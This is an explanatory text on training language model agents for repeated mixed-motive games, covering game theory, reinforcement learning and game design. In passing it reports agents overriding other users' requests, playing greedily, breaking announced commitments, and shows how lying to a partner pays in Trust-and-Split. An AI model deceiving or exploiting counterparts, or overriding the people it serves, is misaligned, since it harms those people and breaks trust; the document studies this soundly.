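# Training Language Model Agents with Conflicting Goals to Act Robustly in Repeated Social Games

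## Background: agents with different goals in repeated games

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. It can download files, make an offer or place an order, usually on behalf of a person or a company. Agents that serve different owners can have conflicting goals. For example, one may try to buy at a low price while another tries to sell at a high one, or several may need a resource that cannot serve them all at once. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, are trying to train agents that work well with cooperative partners in these situations without letting selfish ones exploit them. Their experiments mostly use small games that the same players repeat for many rounds, because researchers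 can measure exactly what each side gains in a game.

### Two cases

In March 2025 SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects, was struggling with crawlers, automated programs that fetch web pages, in this case to collect training data for language models. SourceHut (2025) opened an incident notice on 17 March and closed it on 24 March, and it logged the full time the notice was open, 168.5 hours, as downtime. The disruption affected only the web pages, and other ways of reaching the code kept working. Staff set a trap for crawlers on the busiest parts of the site and blocked whole cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's, so legitimate users on those clouds had to write in for an exemption. The measure that finally worked was Anubis, software that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before a page loads.

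An earlier notice from SourceHut (2025) stayed open for two weeks from 23 January. SourceHut (2026) reported another disruption in June 2026, caused by crawlers that had got past its usual defences. The company's founder, Drew DeVault (2025), estimated in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that he was losing between 20 and 100 per cent of his working week to crawlers.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), the most complete attempt so far to train agents for situations like this one, treats the SourceHut episode as a social dilemma. Each crawler's operator gains by downloading more, but all of them lose if the site goes down. SourceHut named no operators, so we can only infer that several were competing, and much of the harm fell on SourceHut and its users, who were not competing for the data. Still,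 each operator has a clear incentive not to slow its crawler, because slowing down certainly gives up data and saves the site only if the others slow down too.

Agents that bargain with each other are a more direct example. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which agents running on its Claude models traded real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each agent had a $100 budget and instructions from a short interview, and negotiated without asking its owner for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly assigned each employee's agent to Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Employees gave the two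 models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, so the owners of the weaker agents do not seem to have noticed the disadvantage. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. The sequel, *Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026), in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Both markets were friendly ones among colleagues, and Anthropic expects different incentives once companies send agents to trade.

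### Kinds of games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what one player gets depends on what the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss and they have no reason to cooperate. In a fully cooperative game, all players share one payoff, and the only difficulty is coordination. Most dealings between people fall between these extremes and are called mixed-motive games. When two people haggle over a bicycle, for example, both gain if the sale goes through, but a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense.

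Separate owners can turn a shared task into a mixed-motive game, and this seems to hurt results even when the task is mundane. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users share things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. One cause was that some teams stalled as they grew, which would hurt a team with identical goals just as much. Another was that some agents overrode other users' requests, which looks more like a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when the other agent is a peer with its own goals.

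This section covers mixed-motive games, especially social dilemmas, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect, and receive points as follows, player 1's first:

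| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most points against a given strategy of the other player. If player 2 cooperates, player 1's best response is to defect, which earns 5 points instead of 3. If player 2 defects, player 1's best response is still to defect, which earns 1 point instead of 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it earns more points whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, uses this term from game theory.

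A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. It gives the two players 2 points in total, while mutual cooperation would give them 6. Other authors use different payoffs (Tewolde and colleagues use 2, 0, 3 and 1), but in a single round only the order of the payoffs matters. Repeated games usually add the condition that steady cooperation should earn each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other. This game meets that condition, since steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round and taking turns earns an average of 2.5.

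### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

In a repeated game, the same players play for many rounds and can react to what happened earlier. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. Players can punish defection in later rounds.

The threat of punishment cannot sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Because they will do so whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore stress that the players must not know when the game will end. Usually, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ (delta), so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

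The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the simplest form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with players who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. It became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest total score, and it won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the first one's results. It cannot outscore its partner within a match, because it never defects until the partner has, but it won overall by getting other programs into long runs of mutual cooperation.

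How long the game must last for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation is a matter of arithmetic. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the other player's last one, so there are just three ways of playing against it that could be best:

| Play against tit-for-tat | Points by round | Expected total | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − δ) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
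| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Defect and cooperate by turns | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − δ²) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns more than permanent defection once δ exceeds one half, and more than the alternating pattern once δ exceeds two thirds. Above two thirds, no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperating, so tit-for-tat is a best response to itself and two such players are in equilibrium. At a δ of two thirds, the game lasts only three rounds on average.

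Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If the other player always defects, the best response is to always defect too, which earns 1 point a round instead of 0. Two constant defectors are therefore also in equilibrium, however long the game, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Training can end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Cooperating unconditionally does not solve the problem, because the best response to it is to always defect, which earns 5 points a round and leaves the cooperator with 0. Tit-for-tat also has a known weakness: if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round until another accident breaks the pattern. Tit-for-tat is therefore better used as a reference point than as the definition of robust play.

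### Reinforcement learning, as far as needed

A language model agent has to learn a rule like tit-for-tat rather than being programmed with it, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more probable.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model agent, the model is the policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text so far, which contains the rules, the messages and the earlier rounds. The goal is to maximise the discounted return, the sum of present and future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, as δ did in the sums above. If the designer sets γ too low, the objective itself favours defection, even against tit-for-tat.

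The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in the same situation. Formally it is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after action a in situation s, and V is the expected return from s averaged over what the policy might do there. With two players, Piche and colleagues let a stand for both players' actions together. A policy-gradient method has the agent play many games and then shifts the model's weights in the direction of

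Σ γᵗ · Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

averaged over those games. Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took in round t, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, a negative one less likely, and a large one moves the weights further.

V is unknown. One can train a second network to predict it, but this has often proved unstable for language models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus an average reward for the group.

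In a repeated game this is impractical, because the prompt in round five contains everything that happened in rounds one to four, and replaying every such moment many times would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues compare whole games instead. They start every game in a group from the same random seed, so that chance events, such as the values of the items on offer, are the same in each. The advantage in a given round is then the return from that round onward, minus the average return from the same round in the other games of the group. Suppose four games give returns of 12, 9, 6 and 9. The first has an advantage of 12 − 8 = 4, the third of 6 − 10 = −4, and the other two of zero. This takes little computation, but it is an approximation, because the games in a group have usually diverged by the later rounds. An agent whose partner turned hostile in round two is then compared with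 agents whose partners did not.

Piche and colleagues also use low-rank adapters (LoRA) to reduce the resources needed for training. They freeze the original model's weights and train only a small set of added ones, so storing many earlier versions of an agent takes little space.

### When the other player is learning too

Reinforcement learning for a single agent assumes that the environment is stable, meaning that the same action in the same situation has the same range of consequences early and late in training. This holds if the agent's partner is fixed, but not if the partner is also learning, a problem called non-stationarity.

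Suppose two agents mostly cooperate at first, and one happens to find that an occasional defection earns 5 points. It starts to defect more often. The other agent's cooperation, which used to earn 3 points, now often earns 0, so the estimated advantage of cooperating turns negative and that agent drifts towards defection too. Each update was sensible given how the partner was playing at the time, but together the updates moved both agents from 3 points a round towards 1.

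The ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed, so it credits an action with its effects within the game but omits its effect on what the partner will learn from the game. It can therefore undervalue punishing a defector, which may lose points now but, over many updates, teach the other agent that defecting doesn't benefit it.

The simplest way to train several agents is to have each one maximise its own reward with GRPO and treat the others as part of the environment. Piche and colleagues call this multi-agent GRPO. In their experiments, it led language models to play greedily, taking as much as they could for themselves each round whatever the other player did.

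## Deciding what robust play should achieve

Whether greedy play is a failure depends on what one wants from an agent. No opponent can outscore an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so in one sense it is as robust as an agent can be. But it gives up most of what it could have earned with a partner willing to cooperate. To weigh not being outscored against earning more through cooperation, researchers need criteria they can check against scores.

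### Ten rounds with three simple strategies

Piche and colleagues train their agents on ten-round prisoner's dilemma games with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the undiscounted totals when the row strategy plays the column strategy, with the row player's score first.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 30, 30 |
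| **Always defect** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 | 14, 9 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 30, 30 |
| **Highest possible score against this opponent** | 50 | 10 | 32 |

Always defecting is safe because it earns at least 1 point a round, or 10 in total, whatever the other player does. No strategy can guarantee more, since nobody can earn more than 10 against a constant defector. But always defecting gives up the gains from cooperation. Two constant defectors get 10 points each, while two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, which is less than half of the 30 it could have earned by cooperating.

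Tit-for-tat gives up very little safety. Its lowest possible total is 9, one point below the guaranteed 10, because a constant defector can exploit it only in the opening round. When it plays a copy of itself, it scores 20 points more than a defector does against another defector.

Even so, always defecting has the highest total in the table, with 74 points against the three opponents, compared with 69 for tit-for-tat and 60 for always cooperating. Its lead comes from the 50 points it takes from the unconditional cooperator. Without that opponent, tit-for-tat leads by 39 to 24. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) saw the same thing on a much larger scale when they ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. A claim that an agent plays well therefore means little unless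 it specifies the opponents.

### Powers and Shoham's criteria

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, made the class of opponents part of the definition. They proposed three requirements on an agent's average payoff per round:

- Against any opponent in a stated target class, the agent should earn nearly as much as a best response to that opponent would (targeted optimality).
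- Against a copy of itself, it should do nearly as well as in a good equilibrium (compatibility).
- Against anyone at all, it should earn nearly its security level, the most that it can guarantee whatever the other player does (safety).

"Nearly" means within a small margin chosen in advance, with high probability, after a reasonable number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the security level is 1 point a round.

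In the original version, a good equilibrium is one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. If this refers to equilibria of a single round, two constant defectors pass the test, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) instead requires a Pareto-efficient result, one where no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Two copies that always defect fail this test, because each gets 1 point when both could get 3.

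All three requirements concern what the agent earns and leave open how it plays. This was a deliberate break with an older standard called no regret. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves and what the player earned. Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds and gets 30 points. Defecting against those ten cooperations would have earned 50, so the agent's regret is 20. But tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, so always defecting would actually have earned only 14. Powers and Shoham point out that an agent that has to avoid this kind of regret must defect against tit-for-tat in every round.

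Targeted optimality is restricted to a chosen class of opponents because no agent can guarantee a best response to every opponent. Powers and colleagues show this with two opponents. The first cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. The second cooperates until the agent *cooperates* and then defects forever. Over ten rounds, the best possible scores against them are 32 and 50 respectively, but the agent has to make its first move before it can tell them apart. If it cooperates, it can get at most 12 against the second opponent, and if it defects, it can get at most 14 against the first. Powers and colleagues therefore allow a period of experimentation and require the best result still possible after it.

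This works better in long games than in short ones. Powers and Shoham tested their algorithm on games of 200,000 rounds and scored only the last 20,000, whereas a ten-round game leaves almost no time to experiment. A language model agent has to learn most of what it knows about opponents during training. The three requirements are still useful for judging such an agent, but the guarantees that Powers and Shoham proved for their algorithm do not apply to it.

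Targeted optimality also requires the agent to exploit unconditional cooperators if the target class includes them, which some designers will dislike. Because tit-for-tat treats such a partner fairly, it earns 30 when 50 is available and falls far short of this requirement.

### Making cooperation the other player's best response

Those requirements all take the opponent's behaviour as given. Piche and colleagues add a requirement about the incentives the agent creates, which is that its strategy should make cooperation a rational partner's best response. They also want the agent to stop cooperating once evidence shows that the partner is not cooperating. Always cooperating and always defecting both fail, because the best response to either is to defect.

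Tit-for-tat passes if the future matters enough, which with the usual payoffs means a discount factor of at least two thirds. Powers and Shoham's version of the game gives only 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, which lowers the threshold to one third.

Piche and colleagues use discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96, both well above two thirds. However, that threshold assumes a game with no known end, and their games always last ten rounds. Since nobody can punish a defection in the last round, no strategy can make cooperating in all ten rounds a best response. An agent can at most make cooperation worthwhile in the first nine.

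Even that breaks down if both players reason backwards from the end. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last round raises a player's total from 30 to 32 and leaves the partner with 27. If both defect in the last round, they get 28 each. Either player can then raise their total to 30 by defecting from the ninth round on, which leaves the other with 25. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

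It is unclear how much this matters for a trained agent. Piche and colleagues chose a fixed length to save computation, and report that games of random length made no difference to training. The incentive to defect at the end is weak. At a discount factor of 0.9, ten rounds of cooperation with tit-for-tat are worth 19.5 points, and defecting in the last round adds less than 0.8, or about 4 per cent. A learning algorithm could easily miss such a small gain among the noise. An agent might still discover it with more training, or by reasoning explicitly about the end of the game.

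### Extortion

A player can also make cooperation the other's best response and still take an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that do this. One of them looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
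|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the other player defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

It looks like a slightly unreliable version of tit-for-tat. Yet over a long game it forces a fixed relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1).

Both players get 1 point a round from mutual defection, so the extortioner takes three times as much of the gain from cooperation as its victim. The proof writes any weighted sum of the two scores as a fraction whose numerator is a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. One column of that table depends only on the extortioner's probabilities, so the extortioner can choose them to make the determinant zero, which fixes the relation between the scores whatever the other player does. Strategies that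 do this are called zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, in which the multiplier is 1.

The victim can only raise its own score by raising the extortioner's three times as fast, so its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, scoring about 3.73 points a round to the victim's 1.91. A longer memory does not help the victim. But the extortioner cannot usefully keep raising the multiplier above three, because the victim's best score falls towards 1 as the multiplier grows, leaving it less and less reason to cooperate.

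Press and Dyson simulated a player that improved its own score in small steps against a fixed extortioner with a multiplier of 5. In every run, the player ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. Policy-gradient methods improve an agent's score in much the same way, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn to give in to extortion if its training partner happened to play like this.

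The victim can refuse by always defecting, but then both players drop to 1 point a round, so the victim loses 0.91 and the extortioner 2.73. Tit-for-tat also amounts to refusing. It never lets the extortioner get far ahead, and the scores can be equal and also satisfy the threefold relation only if each player gets 1. Tit-for-tat is therefore a poor response to a fixed extortioner, and an agent that meets targeted optimality against such opponents has to give in to them. Pareto efficiency does not help to choose between giving in and refusing, because the extorted outcome is itself Pareto efficient. No other outcome gives the victim more without giving the extortioner less.

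People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, encouraging cooperation but letting the partner come out ahead. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortioners and 68 per cent with the generous programs, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. Against the extortioner with a multiplier of 3, each cut of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation cost the student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9. The extortioners outscored their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners. Some students may not have worked out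 their best response, but Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness is the better explanation, since the generous programs were just as hard to work out.

Refusal only lost those students points, because the programs could not change. Refusal looks more sensible if the extortioner can learn. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) asks what an extortioner should do against a player that will not adapt. It identifies classes of "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner earns the most by offering an equal split. One example is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Against it, the threefold extortioner averages only 2.36 points, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. But win-stay, lose-shift averages 1.45 while it holds out, less than the 1.91 it would get by giving in.

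Whether an agent should give in to an extortioner or refuse depends on whether the extortioner can still change, which the agent may have no way of knowing. If only points matter, giving in is right against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, but refusing can be right against one that learns.

### Why there is no single worst-case score

Robust play is easier to define in two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the standard measure based on this value, exploitability, which is how much more than its own game value an opponent can win by playing a best response to the agent. Because the agent loses whatever the opponent wins, this single number describes the agent's worst case, and it is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

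The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such value, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation can both be equilibria, at 1 and 3 points a round for each player. If mutual defection is used as the baseline anyway, it is worth 10 points over ten rounds. A best response earns 10 points against a constant defector, 32 against tit-for-tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator. The formula then gives exploitabilities of 0, 22 and 40, which makes always defecting perfect play. This is wrong because the formula counts the opponent's gain as the agent's loss. Tit-for-tat still earns 27 points against the opponent that earns 32, whereas two constant defectors earn 10 each.

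The worst opponent is also no longer the most self-interested one. A constant defector holds tit-for-tat to 9 points but earns only 14, less than half of what it could have earned. A designer should worry about the 9 if real opponents want to do harm, and about the 27 if they just want points.

Protecting oneself and punishing the other player can call for different moves. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) separates the two as maximin, which secures the most for oneself, and minimax, which holds the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. Defecting does both in the prisoner's dilemma, but no single move does both in the game of Chicken, where each player dares or yields. In Powers and Shoham's version, players get nothing if both dare and 2 points each if both yield. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Yielding is the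 safe move because it guarantees at least 1 point, but only daring punishes an opponent who dares. An opponent who knows that the agent insists on its security level can therefore dare every time and collect 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two algorithms that meet the safety requirement can never be in equilibrium with each other in this game.

Piche and colleagues therefore offer no worst-case guarantee. They judge robustness by playing their agents against greedy opponents and against new agents trained to earn as much as possible from them, so how informative the result is depends on the opponents chosen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between language model agents that instead measured whether an agent finds opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar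 partners, both when most of the group are copies of it and when it is alone among strangers. The scenarios reward an agent only if it takes such opportunities, so they are a good test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners but a weaker test of how much a determined exploiter could take from the agent.

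## Choosing and building the training games

To train an agent towards these goals, researchers need games in which it can gain by cooperating and lose by trusting the wrong partner. Piche and colleagues use three two-player games of ten rounds each: a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players divide items, and a version of that game in which they have private information and can talk.

### A prisoner's dilemma in disguise

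Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model might play tit-for-tat because experts recommend it in that text, without having inferred anything about its partner. To make this less likely, Piche and colleagues leave out the game's name and call the two moves A and B. They list the payoffs in the prompt, tell the agent to maximise its total points and allow only A or B as an answer.

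This is a thin disguise, especially as the payoffs are still the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) similarly disguised tic-tac-toe by removing its name and replacing X and O with B and W. GPT-5 nano still named the game in 83 per cent of its reasoning summaries, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in nearly all of its own. When they rewrote the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps, the rate fell to 48 per cent for GPT-5 nano and 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

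Drawing new payoffs for every game is a stronger safeguard. Nie, Luo and colleagues did this with zero-sum games in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026). Their model handled textbook games perfectly, but it came close to an equilibrium in only 34 per cent of random games with two moves per player, even counting the best of four attempts. For a social dilemma, the designer would also have to check that each new set of payoffs keeps the right order, since most random tables are not dilemmas.

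### Dividing items of different value

In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players see both sets of values. The values change every round, but the whole collection is always worth the same to each player, and the players always value at least one kind differently. Both players simultaneously propose how many of each kind to keep, without exchanging messages. Their combined score is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more, so cooperating now requires working out who should have what.

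The following rule then divides each kind of item:

items received = quantity × own proposal ÷ max(quantity, sum of both proposals)

If the proposals add up to no more than the quantity available, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the rule scales both proposals down in proportion. For example, if one player asks for all ten hats and the other asks for five, they get 6.67 and 3.33.

The rule comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which adapted an older negotiation game where players took turns making proposals and got nothing unless they agreed. Duque and colleagues explain that without the maximum in the denominator, two players who each asked for one item would get as much as two who each asked for everything.

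A weak model can fail to learn from a game that gives no reward without agreement. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used a game of this kind, and untrained GPT-3.5 reached agreement with itself in only 6.8 per cent of games. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored so rarely that they could not improve. In GRPO, if every game in a group scores zero, every advantage is also zero, so the rewards provide no training signal. Under the proportional rule, different proposals get different scores from the start. Against a partner who asks for all ten hats, asking for six gets 3.75 hats and asking for eight gets 4.44.

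Unfortunately, this signal encourages greed. Asking for more never lowers a player's score in the same round, whereas in the older game two greedy proposals clash and both players get nothing. Greed can hurt a player only through the partner's reaction in later rounds. This suits an experiment on reciprocity, but it makes the game less like real bargaining, where asking for too much can prevent a deal.

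### Trust-and-Split

Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, and adds private information and conversation. In each round, each player gets a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other cannot see. The two hands always differ, so one always beats the other. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. Each player sends one free-form message, and the players take turns speaking first from round to round. Both then propose how many coins to keep, and the proportional rule divides the coins. Before the next round, both players see the hands and the proposals.

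At first, neither player knows what a coin is worth to it. A player with rock knows only that the other has paper or scissors, so it cannot tell whether it has won. The players need to exchange information before they can give the coins to the right player.

If both players are honest and share, the winner asks for all ten coins and gets 100 points, while the loser asks for none and gets 0. Each wins half the time and so averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. When an honest sharer meets a grabber, the sharer gets 50 points with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one, for an average of 25. The grabber gets 100 with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, for an average of 52.5.

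The same arithmetic works for Split No-Comm, if a cooperative player asks for half of any kind that both value equally. The table compares average points per round in the three games:

| | Both share | Sharer meets grabber | Both grab | Gain from grabbing against a sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 67% |
| **Split No-Comm** | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 | 82.5, 82.5 | 11% |
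| **Trust-and-Split** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 | 27.5, 27.5 | 5% |

All three games are social dilemmas, but the temptation to be greedy is much weaker in the two dividing games. A greedy player in those games gains little, while the partner loses about half its points. Learning to share in Trust-and-Split therefore doesn't show that an agent would still share when greed earns a lot.

Lying can pay a player with a losing hand. Suppose player 1 has rock and truthfully announces it, and player 2, who speaks last, has scissors. Player 1 will share if it believes what it hears. Player 2 has three main options:

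| Player 2's choice | Player 2's points | Player 1's points |
|---|---|---|
| Admit to scissors and ask for no coins | 0 | 100 |
| Admit to scissors and ask for all ten | 5 | 50 |
| Claim to have paper and ask for all ten | 10 | 0 |

With the lie, player 2 gains ten points and player 1 loses a hundred. Lying is riskier for whoever speaks first, because that player has to guess the other's hand. A first speaker with scissors who claims paper will fool a partner with rock, but a partner with paper will know the claim is false. The truth would have earned 100 points against the partner with paper. Lying also gains nothing when a player knows their hand is winning, or when their partner asks for everything regardless.

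Showing the hands after each round lets the victim of a lie detect it and retaliate. The victim could not detect the lie from its score alone, because a player that asks for nothing scores 0 whichever hand it had. If the victim grabs in the next round, the liar loses 50 points if it then has the winning hand, or 25 on average, which is more than it gained by lying. Lying therefore benefits a player if its partner keeps trusting it, or in the final round, when the partner can no longer retaliate.

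### Fixed or random length

The opening prompts in Piche and colleagues' published transcripts do not give the number of rounds, so an untrained model effectively faces a game of unknown length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its own analysis on this point. Its prisoner's dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know that, so the standard prediction of constant defection did not apply. Hiding the length works less well in training, because an agent that plays thousands of ten-round games can learn when they end.

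Telling models how many rounds a game will last can sharply change how they play. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth.

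The usual alternative is a random ending. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, guarantees 200 rounds and then continues after each round with a probability of 0.75. In training, random endings make some games very long. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, but the longest game in a batch of 64 will more often than not pass 40 rounds. A fixed length avoids this problem and made no difference to Piche and colleagues' training.

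### Free text or fixed actions

In the games that take the least compute, an agent makes each move with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small model with two billion parameters on four games with two moves per player, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The agent answers with a single letter, and any other answer brings a penalty and does not enter the game's history. Some agents also see how many times each combination of moves has occurred, a summary that keeps the prompt short but omits the order of events. All the training ran on one graphics processor (GPU). Games this simple make it easy to see what an agent has learned, but the agents can't make promises or lie.

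Training takes much longer when the players converse. On a single H100 GPU, one training run takes Piche and colleagues about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split. Repeating the Trust-and-Split run with eight random seeds takes 16 days on one GPU. They chose a single item and one message per player to keep the training time manageable. They also found that a model's behaviour can depend on the required answer format, so results from one format may not hold for another.

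The agent also has to learn when to believe what other agents say. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often untrained models broke commitments they had announced in repeated group games. A Llama model broke them 98 per cent of the time in one game and 10 per cent in another, so an agent cannot simply learn that a particular model is trustworthy.

### Price bargaining and computed rewards

Price bargaining is closer to what companies might want agents to do. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) builds a game in which a buyer has a secret maximum price and a seller has a secret minimum. If these are $100 and $60, there is $40 to share, and a price of $70 gives the buyer $30 and the seller $10. In about 35 per cent of cases no price suits both, so the right outcome is no deal.

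This game tests different skills from Trust-and-Split. It is good for practising haggling and walking away, and an agent that asks for too much can lose the deal. But each negotiation concerns one item and ends with the deal, so an agent cannot learn to reciprocate by rewarding or punishing a partner in later deals.

Free text also makes bargaining hard to score. If an agent writes "would you take $70?", it may be making an offer or just asking. Bergemann and colleagues think another model can't reliably interpret such remarks, so their agents make binding offers through separate commands and use messages only to persuade. Trust-and-Split separates messages from proposals in the same way. A program can then compute the reward by rule. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses rule-based rewards, in a game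 where the buyer has a private budget. A judge model could assess qualities that are hard to count, such as courtesy, but an agent trained on its judgments might learn to sound reasonable rather than to bargain well.

Scoring by rules also has gaps, because the rules cover only what the designer wrote into them. In Trust-and-Split, a lie is not penalized unless the partner reacts to it. In Bergemann and colleagues' game, the part of the reward that depends on the price is zero both when the agent sensibly walks away and when it accepts a deal at a loss. That part therefore gives the agent no reason to refuse a bad deal, and the researchers blame this for their trained agents' tendency to close deals too readily.

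### More than two players

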